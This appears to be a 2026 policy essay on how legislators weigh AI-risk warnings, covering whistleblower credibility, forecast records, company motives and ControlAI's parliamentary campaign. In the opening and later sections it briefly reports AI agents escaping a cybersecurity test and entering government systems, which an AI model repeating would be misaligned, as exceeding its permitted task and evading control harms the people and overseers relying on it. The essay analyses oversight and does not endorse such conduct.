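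It is harder to check what the attack meant than whether it happened. Kokotajlo told the senators that the agents knew they were exceeding their task. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, said in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that the idea that machines had "gone rogue" was the wrong story and a distraction from the real problem. A senator would need the agents' records and an independent expert to choose between these interpretations.

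The proposal on computing power is easy to understand, but its effect is uncertain. Reducing research's share from 50 to 10 percent would cut the computing power available for it by four fifths. If a company's total doubled every year, research would have as much computing power as before in about two years and four months. Kokotajlo never mentioned China in his five minutes, although that was the first thing Vance raised when asked about a pause.

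He told the senators that if the companies were really holding back, progress towards automated research at OpenAI and Anthropic would visibly slow. The companies hold most of the data needed to see that, so the senators could check only if they first obtained the transparency he had asked for.

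## Whom legislators believe: former staff, scientists and company heads

When Kokotajlo told senators there was a 50 percent chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028, they had no way to check the number. Legislators can't check most forecasts about AI, so they judge the forecaster instead. They can ask what the person knows and stands to gain, and whether the person has been right before.

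| | Knowledge | Motive | Forecasting record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former AI company staff | Saw internal work, but only until they left | Often risked money to speak, but may gain attention or a new career | Fairly good on speed in the best-known cases |
| Academic scientists | Understand the technology, but rarely see unreleased models | Have no product to sell, but want funding and influence | Mixed |
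| Company heads | See unreleased models and internal incidents | Want investment, sales and favourable laws | Slightly too optimistic about speed |

### What it costs to leave

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024. In his Senate testimony, he said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly and wanted to speak more freely. OpenAI's exit papers included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. Employees who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not even mention that the agreement existed. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. After the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox that May, OpenAI dropped them and released former staff from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

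When he refused, he expected to lose them, so his refusal works as a costly signal, an act that makes a claim more credible because an insincere person would be unlikely to accept the loss. Suppose a legislator thinks a departing critic is as likely to be insincere as sincere. Suppose also that one in five sincere critics would risk $1.7 million to speak, but only one in fifty insincere critics would. Someone who takes the risk is then ten times as likely to be sincere as insincere, a probability of about 91 percent.

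Some sacrifices are smaller than they look. Anyone who resigns early gives up shares they would have earned by staying, whatever their reason for leaving, and a critic who expects a book contract has less to lose. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic alarmed Congress in September 2026, gave up his equity after only four months at the company. The strength of that signal depends on how much equity he would otherwise have kept.

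Sincere people can also be wrong. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements announcing that the world would end on 21 May.

People who leave to raise an alarm are also not a random sample of a company's staff. Suppose 100 of an AI company's 1,000 employees fear a catastrophe. If one in ten of them resigns and speaks out, legislators will hear ten alarming accounts. They would hear the same number if 300 employees were worried and one in thirty of them did so. The other employees are not neutral either, because a public alarm could lower the value of their shares.

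Legislators therefore also need to know what the people who stayed think. After Coxon resigned, several current Anthropic employees said publicly that they agreed with him. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) reports that one of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at more than 10 percent. The July 2026 letter from more than 1,300 AI company employees is better evidence that concern is widespread, though its signers also selected themselves. An anonymous survey of everyone at a company would be better still.

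### The Senate hearing of September 2024

On 17 September 2024, four former insiders testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. William Saunders had done research at OpenAI, and Helen Toner had been on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman. Margaret Mitchell had worked at Google and David Evan Harris at Meta.

Saunders said that for long periods, security flaws at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced systems. He also said that companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work, in as little as three years, which would be September 2027. He could know about the flaws first-hand, and the senators could have checked his account by demanding records from OpenAI. His experience was less of a guide to AGI, because nobody at OpenAI had seen it.

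Toner told the senators that insiders and the public differed most over AGI, which the companies took seriously as a goal and many outsiders did not. She was well placed to know what the companies believed, so her testimony is useful to a legislator who suspects that talk of superintelligence is only marketing. But she had been in a bitter dispute with Altman. Mitchell and Harris were more concerned with AI that companies had already released, so the four insiders, though all critical, did not give the same warning.

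Former staff are most valuable when they testify to facts. A legislator can ask them which safety test a company skipped, when, and who else knows. But this knowledge goes out of date. By September 2026, Kokotajlo had been away from OpenAI for more than two years, and he quoted a statement published by a current researcher, Dan Selsam, to describe life inside the company.

### What insiders may disclose

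In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress concerns about risk, and to let staff report such concerns anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts. An employee who reports that the company is training a model it can't control may have no legal protection, since training such a model may be legal.

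California's AI law, enacted in September 2025, partly closed the gap. It bars developers from punishing employees who tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. But this protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so it may not help an ordinary engineer who notices something alarming. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers throughout the United States.

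Better protection would also lead more people to speak out, but because they would risk less, their willingness to do so would give legislators weaker evidence of sincerity. This is worth accepting if they bring documents, because a document is just as informative whether or not the person who hands it over has suffered for it.

### Scientists

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly. Leaving was probably less of a sacrifice for him than for Kokotajlo, since he was near retirement and already wealthy. But his warning was persuasive because he had helped to invent the methods behind modern AI and said that a part of him now regretted his life's work, which people rarely say unless they mean it.

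García Martínez cites Hinton and Yoshua Bengio when parliamentarians suggest that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investment. This is a good answer because neither man has an AI company to promote. Scientists can still have their own interests, and Bengio now runs a safety research nonprofit that needs donors.

The most distinguished scientists disagree about the danger, however, so a legislator who wants to defer to them has to choose between them. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun. In 2023 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called the idea that AI would take over the world "preposterously ridiculous".

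Scientific brilliance does not guarantee good forecasts either. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ plenty of radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker, had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses, including Hinton's. The sample is tiny and includes only the "loudest" forecasts, which are unlikely to be typical.

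### Advertising, capture or cash

Company heads know more than anyone about the latest AI, but legislators also have the most reasons to distrust them. The oldest suspicion is that they warn of catastrophe to make their products look powerful. But some of them were worried before they had AI products to sell. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

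Another charge is regulatory capture. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress for a law with independent audits and government power to block new models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called this obvious regulatory capture, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

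Sacks argues that such rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and start-ups can't. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, if audits cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03 percent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with annual revenue of $20 million would spend all of its revenue.

The argument is much weaker if the law applies only to the largest developers. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei wants rules for "frontier" companies, which build the most advanced models, though his proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Sacks also objected that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Congress could exempt those models, but exempting more small developers would leave more of the risk from small models unregulated.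 VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about small models too, particularly ones that anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

In September Sacks had proposed a different test, in effect asking the companies to give something up to show they were sincere. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he told them to slow down without asking for anything in return, and that he preferred product liability to government approvals. A sincere company might still refuse, because slowing down alone could lose it customers to less careful rivals without making anyone safer. Anthropic has done a little of what Sacks wanted. Amodei says it postponed some releases and delayed training its next model by six weeks.

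Whether that was a sacrifice depends on the company's finances. In *The American Prospect*, a left-wing magazine, Wimbish and Dayen argue that the companies' real reason for wanting to slow down could be that they are spending too much, and they describe the largest companies' plans to coordinate as "cartelization". In a follow-up, *Will an AI Slowdown Tank the Economy?*, Dayen (2026) adds that a slowdown would hurt chip suppliers and Wall Street, which profit from the construction boom, even if it suited Anthropic and OpenAI.

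Anthropic's accounts support this explanation up to a point. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the company lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter, mostly because of computing costs, and expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years. Such a company might well welcome a law that made its rivals spend less too. However, about $448 billion of that spending is already committed and falls due before the end of 2030, and Anthropic says it needs significant revenue growth to meet its obligations. A slowdown would reduce the cost of training new models, but it would also make it harder for Anthropic to earn the money to pay for computing power it has already promised to buy.

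The financial explanation also fits badly with the idea that the warnings are advertising, because a chief executive can't easily use the same warning to attract more investment and to justify spending less of it. Different motives may have dominated at different times, but a critic who picks whichever explanation is convenient will never find a warning sincere.

A warning can be true even if the company giving it stands to profit. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, backed international limits after years of opposing regulation. Some Europeans suspected that it hoped to profit from selling substitutes, but CFCs were destroying ozone whatever DuPont's motives. A profit motive is a better reason to distrust the law a company proposes than to dismiss the danger it describes. Legislators can check a company's warning against what scientists and former staff say, and ask people who don't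 compete with Anthropic to draft the rules.

### "Please shut up"

By October 2026 many politicians had tired of hearing the people building AI warn of catastrophe. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers disliked how executives switched between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in the same appearance.

Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said the industry was "tripping over [its] own shoelaces" as it tried to sell AI to the public. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". The Democrats Curi quotes were more concerned about the executives' wealth and influence. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wanted his party to campaign against the industry's political money, and Representative Ro Khanna of California said nobody could trust billionaires to keep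 people safe.

The two messages are compatible, since a technology can bring great benefits and still carry a serious risk of disaster. But a listener may reasonably wonder why someone who thinks AI might kill everyone is building it. Company heads usually answer that others would build it anyway, with less care. Someone who believed this would keep building, but so would someone who only wanted to get rich, so a legislator can infer little about a company head's motives from his decision to continue.

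Anthropic's conduct that autumn may have done more damage than its gloomy speeches. Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September but did not disclose that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and published the news on a Friday evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic says it briefed the government once it had finished reviewing the incidents. Legislators rely on company heads mainly for facts that nobody else has, so a delay like this is a good reason to trust them less.

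Anthropic also published a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws, although it had broadly opposed doing so, and then retreated from parts of the bill. The draft further angered critics by defining an AI catastrophe as an event that killed at least 50 people, which they considered callous, although California and other states use similar definitions.

### Who has been right about speed

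Forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to check than motives. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders slightly overestimated the pace, and Todd suggests that what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

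| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: a time horizon of 3 hours, at 80% success, by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
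| Median AI researcher in 2024: AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054 | September 2026 |

Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025 fits Todd's rule. The AI Forecast Ledger counts it as a miss, but Kokotajlo says that by September 2026 AI was writing almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI.

Todd is not a neutral judge, because he scored himself and has argued since March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. Most of the forecasts he scored concern test scores and revenue, which have grown faster than AI's effects on the wider economy. He notes that most forecasters, himself included, rightly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now. Not everyone underestimated test scores. A forecaster on the blog Planned Obsolescence, looking back at predictions for 2025, had been somewhat too optimistic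 about them and much too pessimistic about revenue.

Kokotajlo's scenario, *AI 2027*, has fared well by comparison. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimated that AI was advancing at about 65 percent of the speed in the scenario. OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on a well-known coding test in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, below the predicted 85 percent. The leading company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, while the authors had expected a lead of three to nine months. They also admitted that an error in a graph they had published with the scenario made its predictions for AI time horizons too aggressive.

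Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75 percent in July, and Todd puts it at 70 to 90 percent. So a scenario that was a little too fast has been more accurate than most cautious forecasts. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of his main predictions as on track, four as open or too early to grade, and one, that openly released models would fade away, as clearly wrong.

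Kokotajlo and his colleagues have also changed their forecasts repeatedly, moving the dates later during 2025. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and wrote that they felt "somewhat more confident".

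Less than three months later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. The group's most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance to an acceleration that large by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) accept that their model was wrong, and all of them now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. A senator relying on Kokotajlo's forecast of a 50 percent chance by the end of 2028 would have had an outdated figure within six weeks.

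Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and these forecasters publish their reasons and their mistakes. But they were surprised in November and could be surprised again, in either direction, and their new forecast depends heavily on METR's study of a single company.

### From speed to catastrophe

A good record of predicting AI capabilities is only weak support for a prediction of catastrophe. Suppose a legislator gives a 20 percent chance to AI advancing fast and being dangerous, 30 percent to AI advancing fast and staying under control, and 50 percent to slow progress. If AI then advances in a way that is three times as likely under either fast view as under the slow one, the chances should become 30, 45 and 25 percent.

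The legislator's estimate of the chance of danger has risen by half, but only because slow progress now looks less likely. Fast, controllable AI is still one and a half times as likely as fast, dangerous AI, so evidence of speed alone cannot raise the chance of danger above 40 percent.

That evidence could come from predictions about how AI systems will behave. Kokotajlo says he predicted that developers would find it harder to follow AI models' reasoning, as they now do. *AI 2027* made a less alarming prediction, that 2025 would bring no incidents as extreme as some in 2023 and 2024, when chatbots had threatened users or told them to die. Its authors list a possible counterexample from July 2025, when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", although users had partly provoked it. Legislators could ask both warners and sceptics to write down such predictions, then compare them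 with what happened a year later.

### False alarms

Suppose a legislator gives even odds to a warner who says there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe this year and a sceptic who says 1 percent. The year passes quietly. The warner thought this had a 90 percent chance of happening and the sceptic thought it had a 99 percent chance, so the legislator's trust in the warner should fall to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.90}{0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.99} \approx 0.48$$

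A quiet year is almost exactly what both of them predicted, so it should lower trust in the warner only from 50 to about 48 percent. If nothing else changes, even many quiet years should have a limited effect.

| Quiet years | Trust in the warner | Yearly risk the legislator should assume |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 48% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 38% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 28% | 3.5% |
| 17 | 17% | 2.5% |

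The $50 billion law, which removes a fifth of the risk and breaks even at a yearly risk of 2.5 percent, would therefore stay worthwhile through about 17 years without a disaster. Few politicians would defend it that long, because people tend to treat the absence of a disaster as proof that the warning was wrong. False alarms seem to make people less careful. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false.

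Listeners are right to judge a failed forecast more harshly when it gave high odds and a date. Lifland and colleagues say that AI will "likely" be able to replace human researchers in 2027. If that means a 65 percent chance and a sceptic says 10 percent, a legislator's trust in the forecasters should fall from 50 to 28 percent if 2027 passes without such AI. The failure would be evidence against their forecast of speed, but much weaker evidence about whether such AI would be dangerous.

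Someone who expects to lose credibility after a false alarm has a reason not to report exactly what they know. *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, by Saed Alizamir and his co-authors, models this using an agency such as the World Health Organization. The agency privately receives early information about a threat and decides what to tell an audience that can take precautions. It wants the audience to respond correctly today, but also to believe it next time. Its reputation is the audience's belief about how accurate its information is.

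In the model, the agency tells the whole truth only if its reputation is moderate. With a poor reputation it plays down threats, and does so more as its reputation improves. With a very good reputation it sometimes exaggerates them, and does so more as its reputation worsens. An audience should therefore allow for some exaggeration from a source it trusts highly, and should not be very reassured when a source it distrusts says all is well.

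The model assumes recurring events, such as epidemics, so that the audience can compare warnings with outcomes. Nobody can build such a record on human extinction. AI companies' reports of safety incidents fit the model better, because the companies have private information and will have to report again. If the model applies to them, a company with a poor reputation has an incentive to play incidents down, and the incentive grows as its reputation begins to recover.

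Warners can also lose credibility before their forecasts can be tested. After Coxon's resignation, the senior Democrat on one House committee told Axios, anonymously, "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker said people who brought "extreme predictions like that" usually undermined their credibility. Discounting extreme predictions is sensible on most subjects, since most of them turn out false, but it would have worked badly for the speed of AI, where many of the forecasts that sounded moderate in early 2025 were the furthest from the truth.

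The same lawmaker agreed that Congress needed a better understanding of AI and supported a special committee on the subject. The lawmaker said it would be "a waste" for their own staff to spend time learning about AI when such a committee could "do that work for me".

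## Britain and Canada: what direct briefing has achieved

The British government took warnings of catastrophe from AI seriously earlier than most governments did. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a plan that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. In May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and his office mentioned "existential threats" in its account of the meeting. That November he hosted the summit at Bletchley Park where governments signed the declaration on catastrophic harm. He also founded the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests powerful models. Companies give it access voluntarily, because Sunak had decided not to "rush to regulate".

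### The promise of a law

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election went further, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won, the King's Speech said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". García Martínez quotes Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, telling a security conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", but Kyle never introduced a bill.

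*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that by October 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham's government was struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address. On 2 December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would seek common international standards before introducing a domestic law. They hope to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to secure those standards.

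Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further on 6 December, telling the BBC that no single country could pass a law on the most advanced AI and that Britain might lose access to the best models if it tried, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. He also opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, although the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had just called for such testing to become the norm. Officials fear that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

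California and the European Union have both legislated alone, so Reynolds was wrong to say that nobody can. But companies would find either harder to abandon than Britain, because California is home to most of the leading companies and the EU is a much larger market. Britain does risk losing access to models, though the risk may be modest. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research comparing model releases with those in the United States, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU. The EU has binding rules on general-purpose models and Britain has none, so the difference of four percentage points is a rough estimate of the share of releases that companies delay or withhold because of such rules. Other European laws can also delay a release.

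Labour's promise therefore has no bill and no date, and a senior minister now argues against keeping it.

### 125 signatures

ControlAI started contacting British politicians in December 2024, five months after Britain promised binding AI regulation. It asked them to support a short statement that opens with what Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have said about the risk of extinction. The statement says that specialised AI benefits science and public services, but that "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security". It ends by asking Britain to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

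This commits a signatory to less than it may seem to. The sentence on extinction reports what other people have stated, so someone could sign it while privately thinking them wrong. The claim about superintelligence is the signatory's own, and it is strong because it uses "would" rather than "could". The demand for regulation names no bill or deadline, and it was already party policy for Labour MPs. The statement does not call for a ban on superintelligence, which is ControlAI's ultimate goal.

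By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed more than 70 politicians, and about one in three had signed. By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories, according to an assessment by lgonza and a co-author, who belong to the Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI. About three full-time advisers had held more than 160 meetings, and 48.5 percent of the briefed politicians who did not already support the campaign had gone on to sign.

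If the two rates count the same thing, roughly 23 of the first 70 politicians signed, and 54 of the next 90, or about 60 percent. García Martínez and her colleagues may have improved their pitch, or the growing list of names may have reassured people. AI was also in the news more. But some of the first 70 may have signed months after their briefing, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

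Many of the 125 signatures did not come from briefings. The published success rate of 48.5 percent leaves out politicians who signed by email or before their meeting started. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, assuming each was with a different politician who had not yet signed. The other 47, more than a third of the total, must have come some other way. Constituents' emails account for only five to ten of them by lgonza's estimate, although ControlAI's British supporters sent more than 10,000. Most of the remaining signers probably signed because ControlAI asked them to. Their signatures show that the statement is easy to accept, but they are not evidence that briefings persuade politicians.

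Self-selection is a bigger problem. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, says the campaign began with cold outreach to every British lawmaker. The two Houses of Parliament and the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have about 1,700 members in total. Fewer than one in ten took a meeting, and those who did were probably the more sympathetic ones. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how many of them would have signed after reading a one-page letter.

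The campaign did disprove the prediction, which García Martínez and her colleagues heard at the outset, that no lawmaker would support such strong wording. According to lgonza, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI when ControlAI began. Almost none of the 125 would have signed anything similar without the campaign, because nobody else in Britain was asking them to on that scale. It is less certain how many now believe superintelligence is dangerous enough to justify an expensive law.

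The signatories also have limited power. Ninety-three sit at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 47 of the 650 MPs, or 7 percent, have signed. Most are backbenchers with no government post, since ministers have to defend government policy in public and can hardly sign a demand to change it. The other 32 signatories belonged to devolved legislatures, which have little say over AI companies. Scotland and Wales held elections two days after the count, so some of them may have lost their seats.

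Signing also carries little political risk. In a poll that ControlAI ran with YouGov, 87 percent of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems were safe before release. The pace of signing may be slowing. ControlAI averaged about eight new supporters a month until the end of January 2026, when it had more than 110, but gained at most five a month from then until May.

### How eight other campaigns did

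To judge whether 125 is a lot, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight well-known British campaigns on how many people each had signed up, how long it took, how many staff worked on it, and how much it asked of its supporters. They conclude that ControlAI's campaign is among the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics, and that giving it more money would be among the most cost-effective things that people worried about extinction could do. They declare a conflict of interest. Some of ControlAI's staff founded the Torchbearer Community, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft.

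Several of the comparisons are not much help, because one campaign collected pledges from local councillors, another collected them from voters, and a third was a group of MPs writing open letters. Three others asked national politicians to support a specific demand, as ControlAI does. The table counts only MPs, because they have the most power to pass a law.

| Campaign | Demand | MPs | Time | MPs per month |
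|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules on the most powerful AI | about 47 | 16 months | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | about 5½ years | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | about 12 months | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask | A climate change law | 412 | 3½ years | 9.8 |

On this count ControlAI recruited at the same pace as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two. It looks faster in the published comparison because peers and devolved members make up almost two thirds of its total. But the other campaigns had large advantages. Before the People's Pledge began, a poll found that 61 percent of the public wanted a referendum on the EU. Boris Johnson signed the pledge within ten days. Zero Hour started after Parliament had adopted a net zero emissions target. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament, and most politicians had never thought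 about its subject. Its pace has been good for a new cause, but not exceptional.

The assessment also overstates how much ControlAI asks of politicians. It rates the request as "high", and its example of a request at that level is publicly backing specific legislation. Zero Hour's supporters do that, but ControlAI's statement names no legislation. The comparison doesn't support the advice on funding either, because it measures how quickly a campaign collects names. A donor also needs to know how likely those names are to lead to a law, and how much that law would reduce the risk.

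The Big Ask, a campaign that Friends of the Earth launched in May 2005, shows what further success would look like. More than 100 organisations joined, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. In all, 412 MPs, 64 percent of the Commons, signed an early day motion, which MPs put their names to but almost never debate. That is an even smaller commitment than ControlAI's, but the motion called for a particular bill. In September 2006 David Cameron, then leader of the opposition, demanded the bill too, so the Labour government risked looking less green than the Conservatives. Ministers announced a bill that November. The Climate Change Act became law in 2008 and committed Britain to cut its emissions by 80 percent by 2050.

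Easy commitments can therefore lead to a law if there are enough of them and ministers have a text to adopt. ControlAI has the support of about a ninth as many MPs as the Big Ask had, and no main party leader is trying to be tougher on superintelligence than the government.

### From the Lords to an amendment

After the signatures, the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened one of them on 8 January 2026. He called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity", according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary debates. He asked what the government was doing about a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, that autonomous AI systems "may evade human oversight and control". In debates like this, a minister has to reply, but there is no vote at the end.

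Peers would have discussed AI law without ControlAI. Another Conservative, Lord Holmes of Richmond, also opened a debate on the case for a general AI bill on 4 June 2026, according to Parallel Parliament. Holmes had introduced an AI bill in November 2023, a year before ControlAI's first briefings. The campaign probably changed what peers discussed more than how often they debated AI, by getting them to talk about superintelligence and extinction by name.

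The most concrete result was NC12, a proposed amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which aims to protect essential services and data centres from cyber-attacks. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, tabled it on 18 March 2026. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* confirms that the group worked with him on the amendment. Eleven other MPs sponsored it: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and one independent.

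NC12 would have let ministers take the power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, in an emergency. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* sets three conditions: something must have compromised an important computer network, an AI system must have caused or contributed to this, and the result must pose a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale harm to human life. Data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular drills. A minister who used the power would have had to report to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court could have cancelled the order.

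The power in NC12 would have done little about loss of control in an AI company's own laboratory. It covered only AI systems available to many people in Britain or to essential services, so it would not have applied to a model that a company used only internally to automate its research. Also, most of the leading companies' data centres are abroad. The power was better suited to an AI-assisted attack on British hospitals or power stations.

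The amendment would have required ministers to report every six months on a group of dangerous systems, "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'". ControlAI said it could put the first definition of superintelligence into law, but the wording describes this wider group rather than superintelligence alone. Computer Weekly reported at the time that the government had not endorsed the proposal.

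### What happened to NC12

The Commons debated the amendment on 16 June 2026. According to Hansard's *Parliamentary Debates* (2026), its sponsor, Sobel, argued mainly from the familiar danger of cyber-attacks, including one in 2024 that disrupted more than 11,000 hospital appointments. He mentioned superintelligence only briefly, near the end, although the campaign that produced the amendment speaks bluntly about extinction in private. Another Labour MP, Melanie Ward, was more direct. She told the Commons that superintelligent systems could begin to act outside human control, with "extremely dangerous consequences for humanity", and that Britain had no way to switch them off. A third Labour MP, Luke Myer, also called for last-resort powers.

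Sobel did not ask for a vote. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, replied that the bill already let the government give orders to the organisations it regulates if a compromised network, or the threat of one, endangered national security. Ministers could, for example, tell an organisation to isolate an AI model and stop using it. He agreed to meet Sobel and Ward.

Narayan's answer was partly right, because the power he described applies as soon as there is a threat, while NC12 required an actual compromise. But he offered nothing to replace the shutdown equipment and the drills, and an order to shut down a data centre is of little use if nobody there has practised doing it.

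NC12 would almost certainly have lost a vote. MPs voted on three other amendments that day, all with support from opposition parties. The government won each time, by between 84 and 178 votes, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. By not forcing a vote, Sobel spared Labour colleagues from having to rebel and got a meeting with the minister.

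After the bill left the Commons, parliamentarians complained in a debate on 14 July that it had an "AI-shaped hole", as Howse (2026) reports in *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*. In October the government proposed a clause of its own. Smith says it would let ministers inspect AI developers anywhere in the world, test their models or make the developers run tests, and penalise those that refused. It could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on its model enough to make the developer a critical supplier. Smith objected that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine such broad powers, on 26 October.

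The government's clause went further than NC12 in some ways, because it covered foreign companies and did not require an emergency. ControlAI may have helped create the conditions for it, but a more obvious explanation is that AI agents had escaped from test environments during 2026 and got into government systems. In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee gave those incidents as its reason for concern in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

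The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including no legal right to examine models, no controls on how companies train AI and use it internally, and no power to stop a dangerous system. It evidently did not think the powers Narayan had described in June were enough. One of its members, Chris Bloore, had sponsored NC12. The government by convention replies to such reports within two months, so an answer is due in January 2027. Reynolds has already rejected one possible remedy, mandatory testing before release, but Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

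### The Canadian hearings

ControlAI obtained a stronger kind of response in Canada, with fewer staff. One employee met about 100 lawmakers in roughly nine months, and Miotti says this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. A hearing goes further than a signed statement because it is part of a formal inquiry and puts the warnings on the public record.

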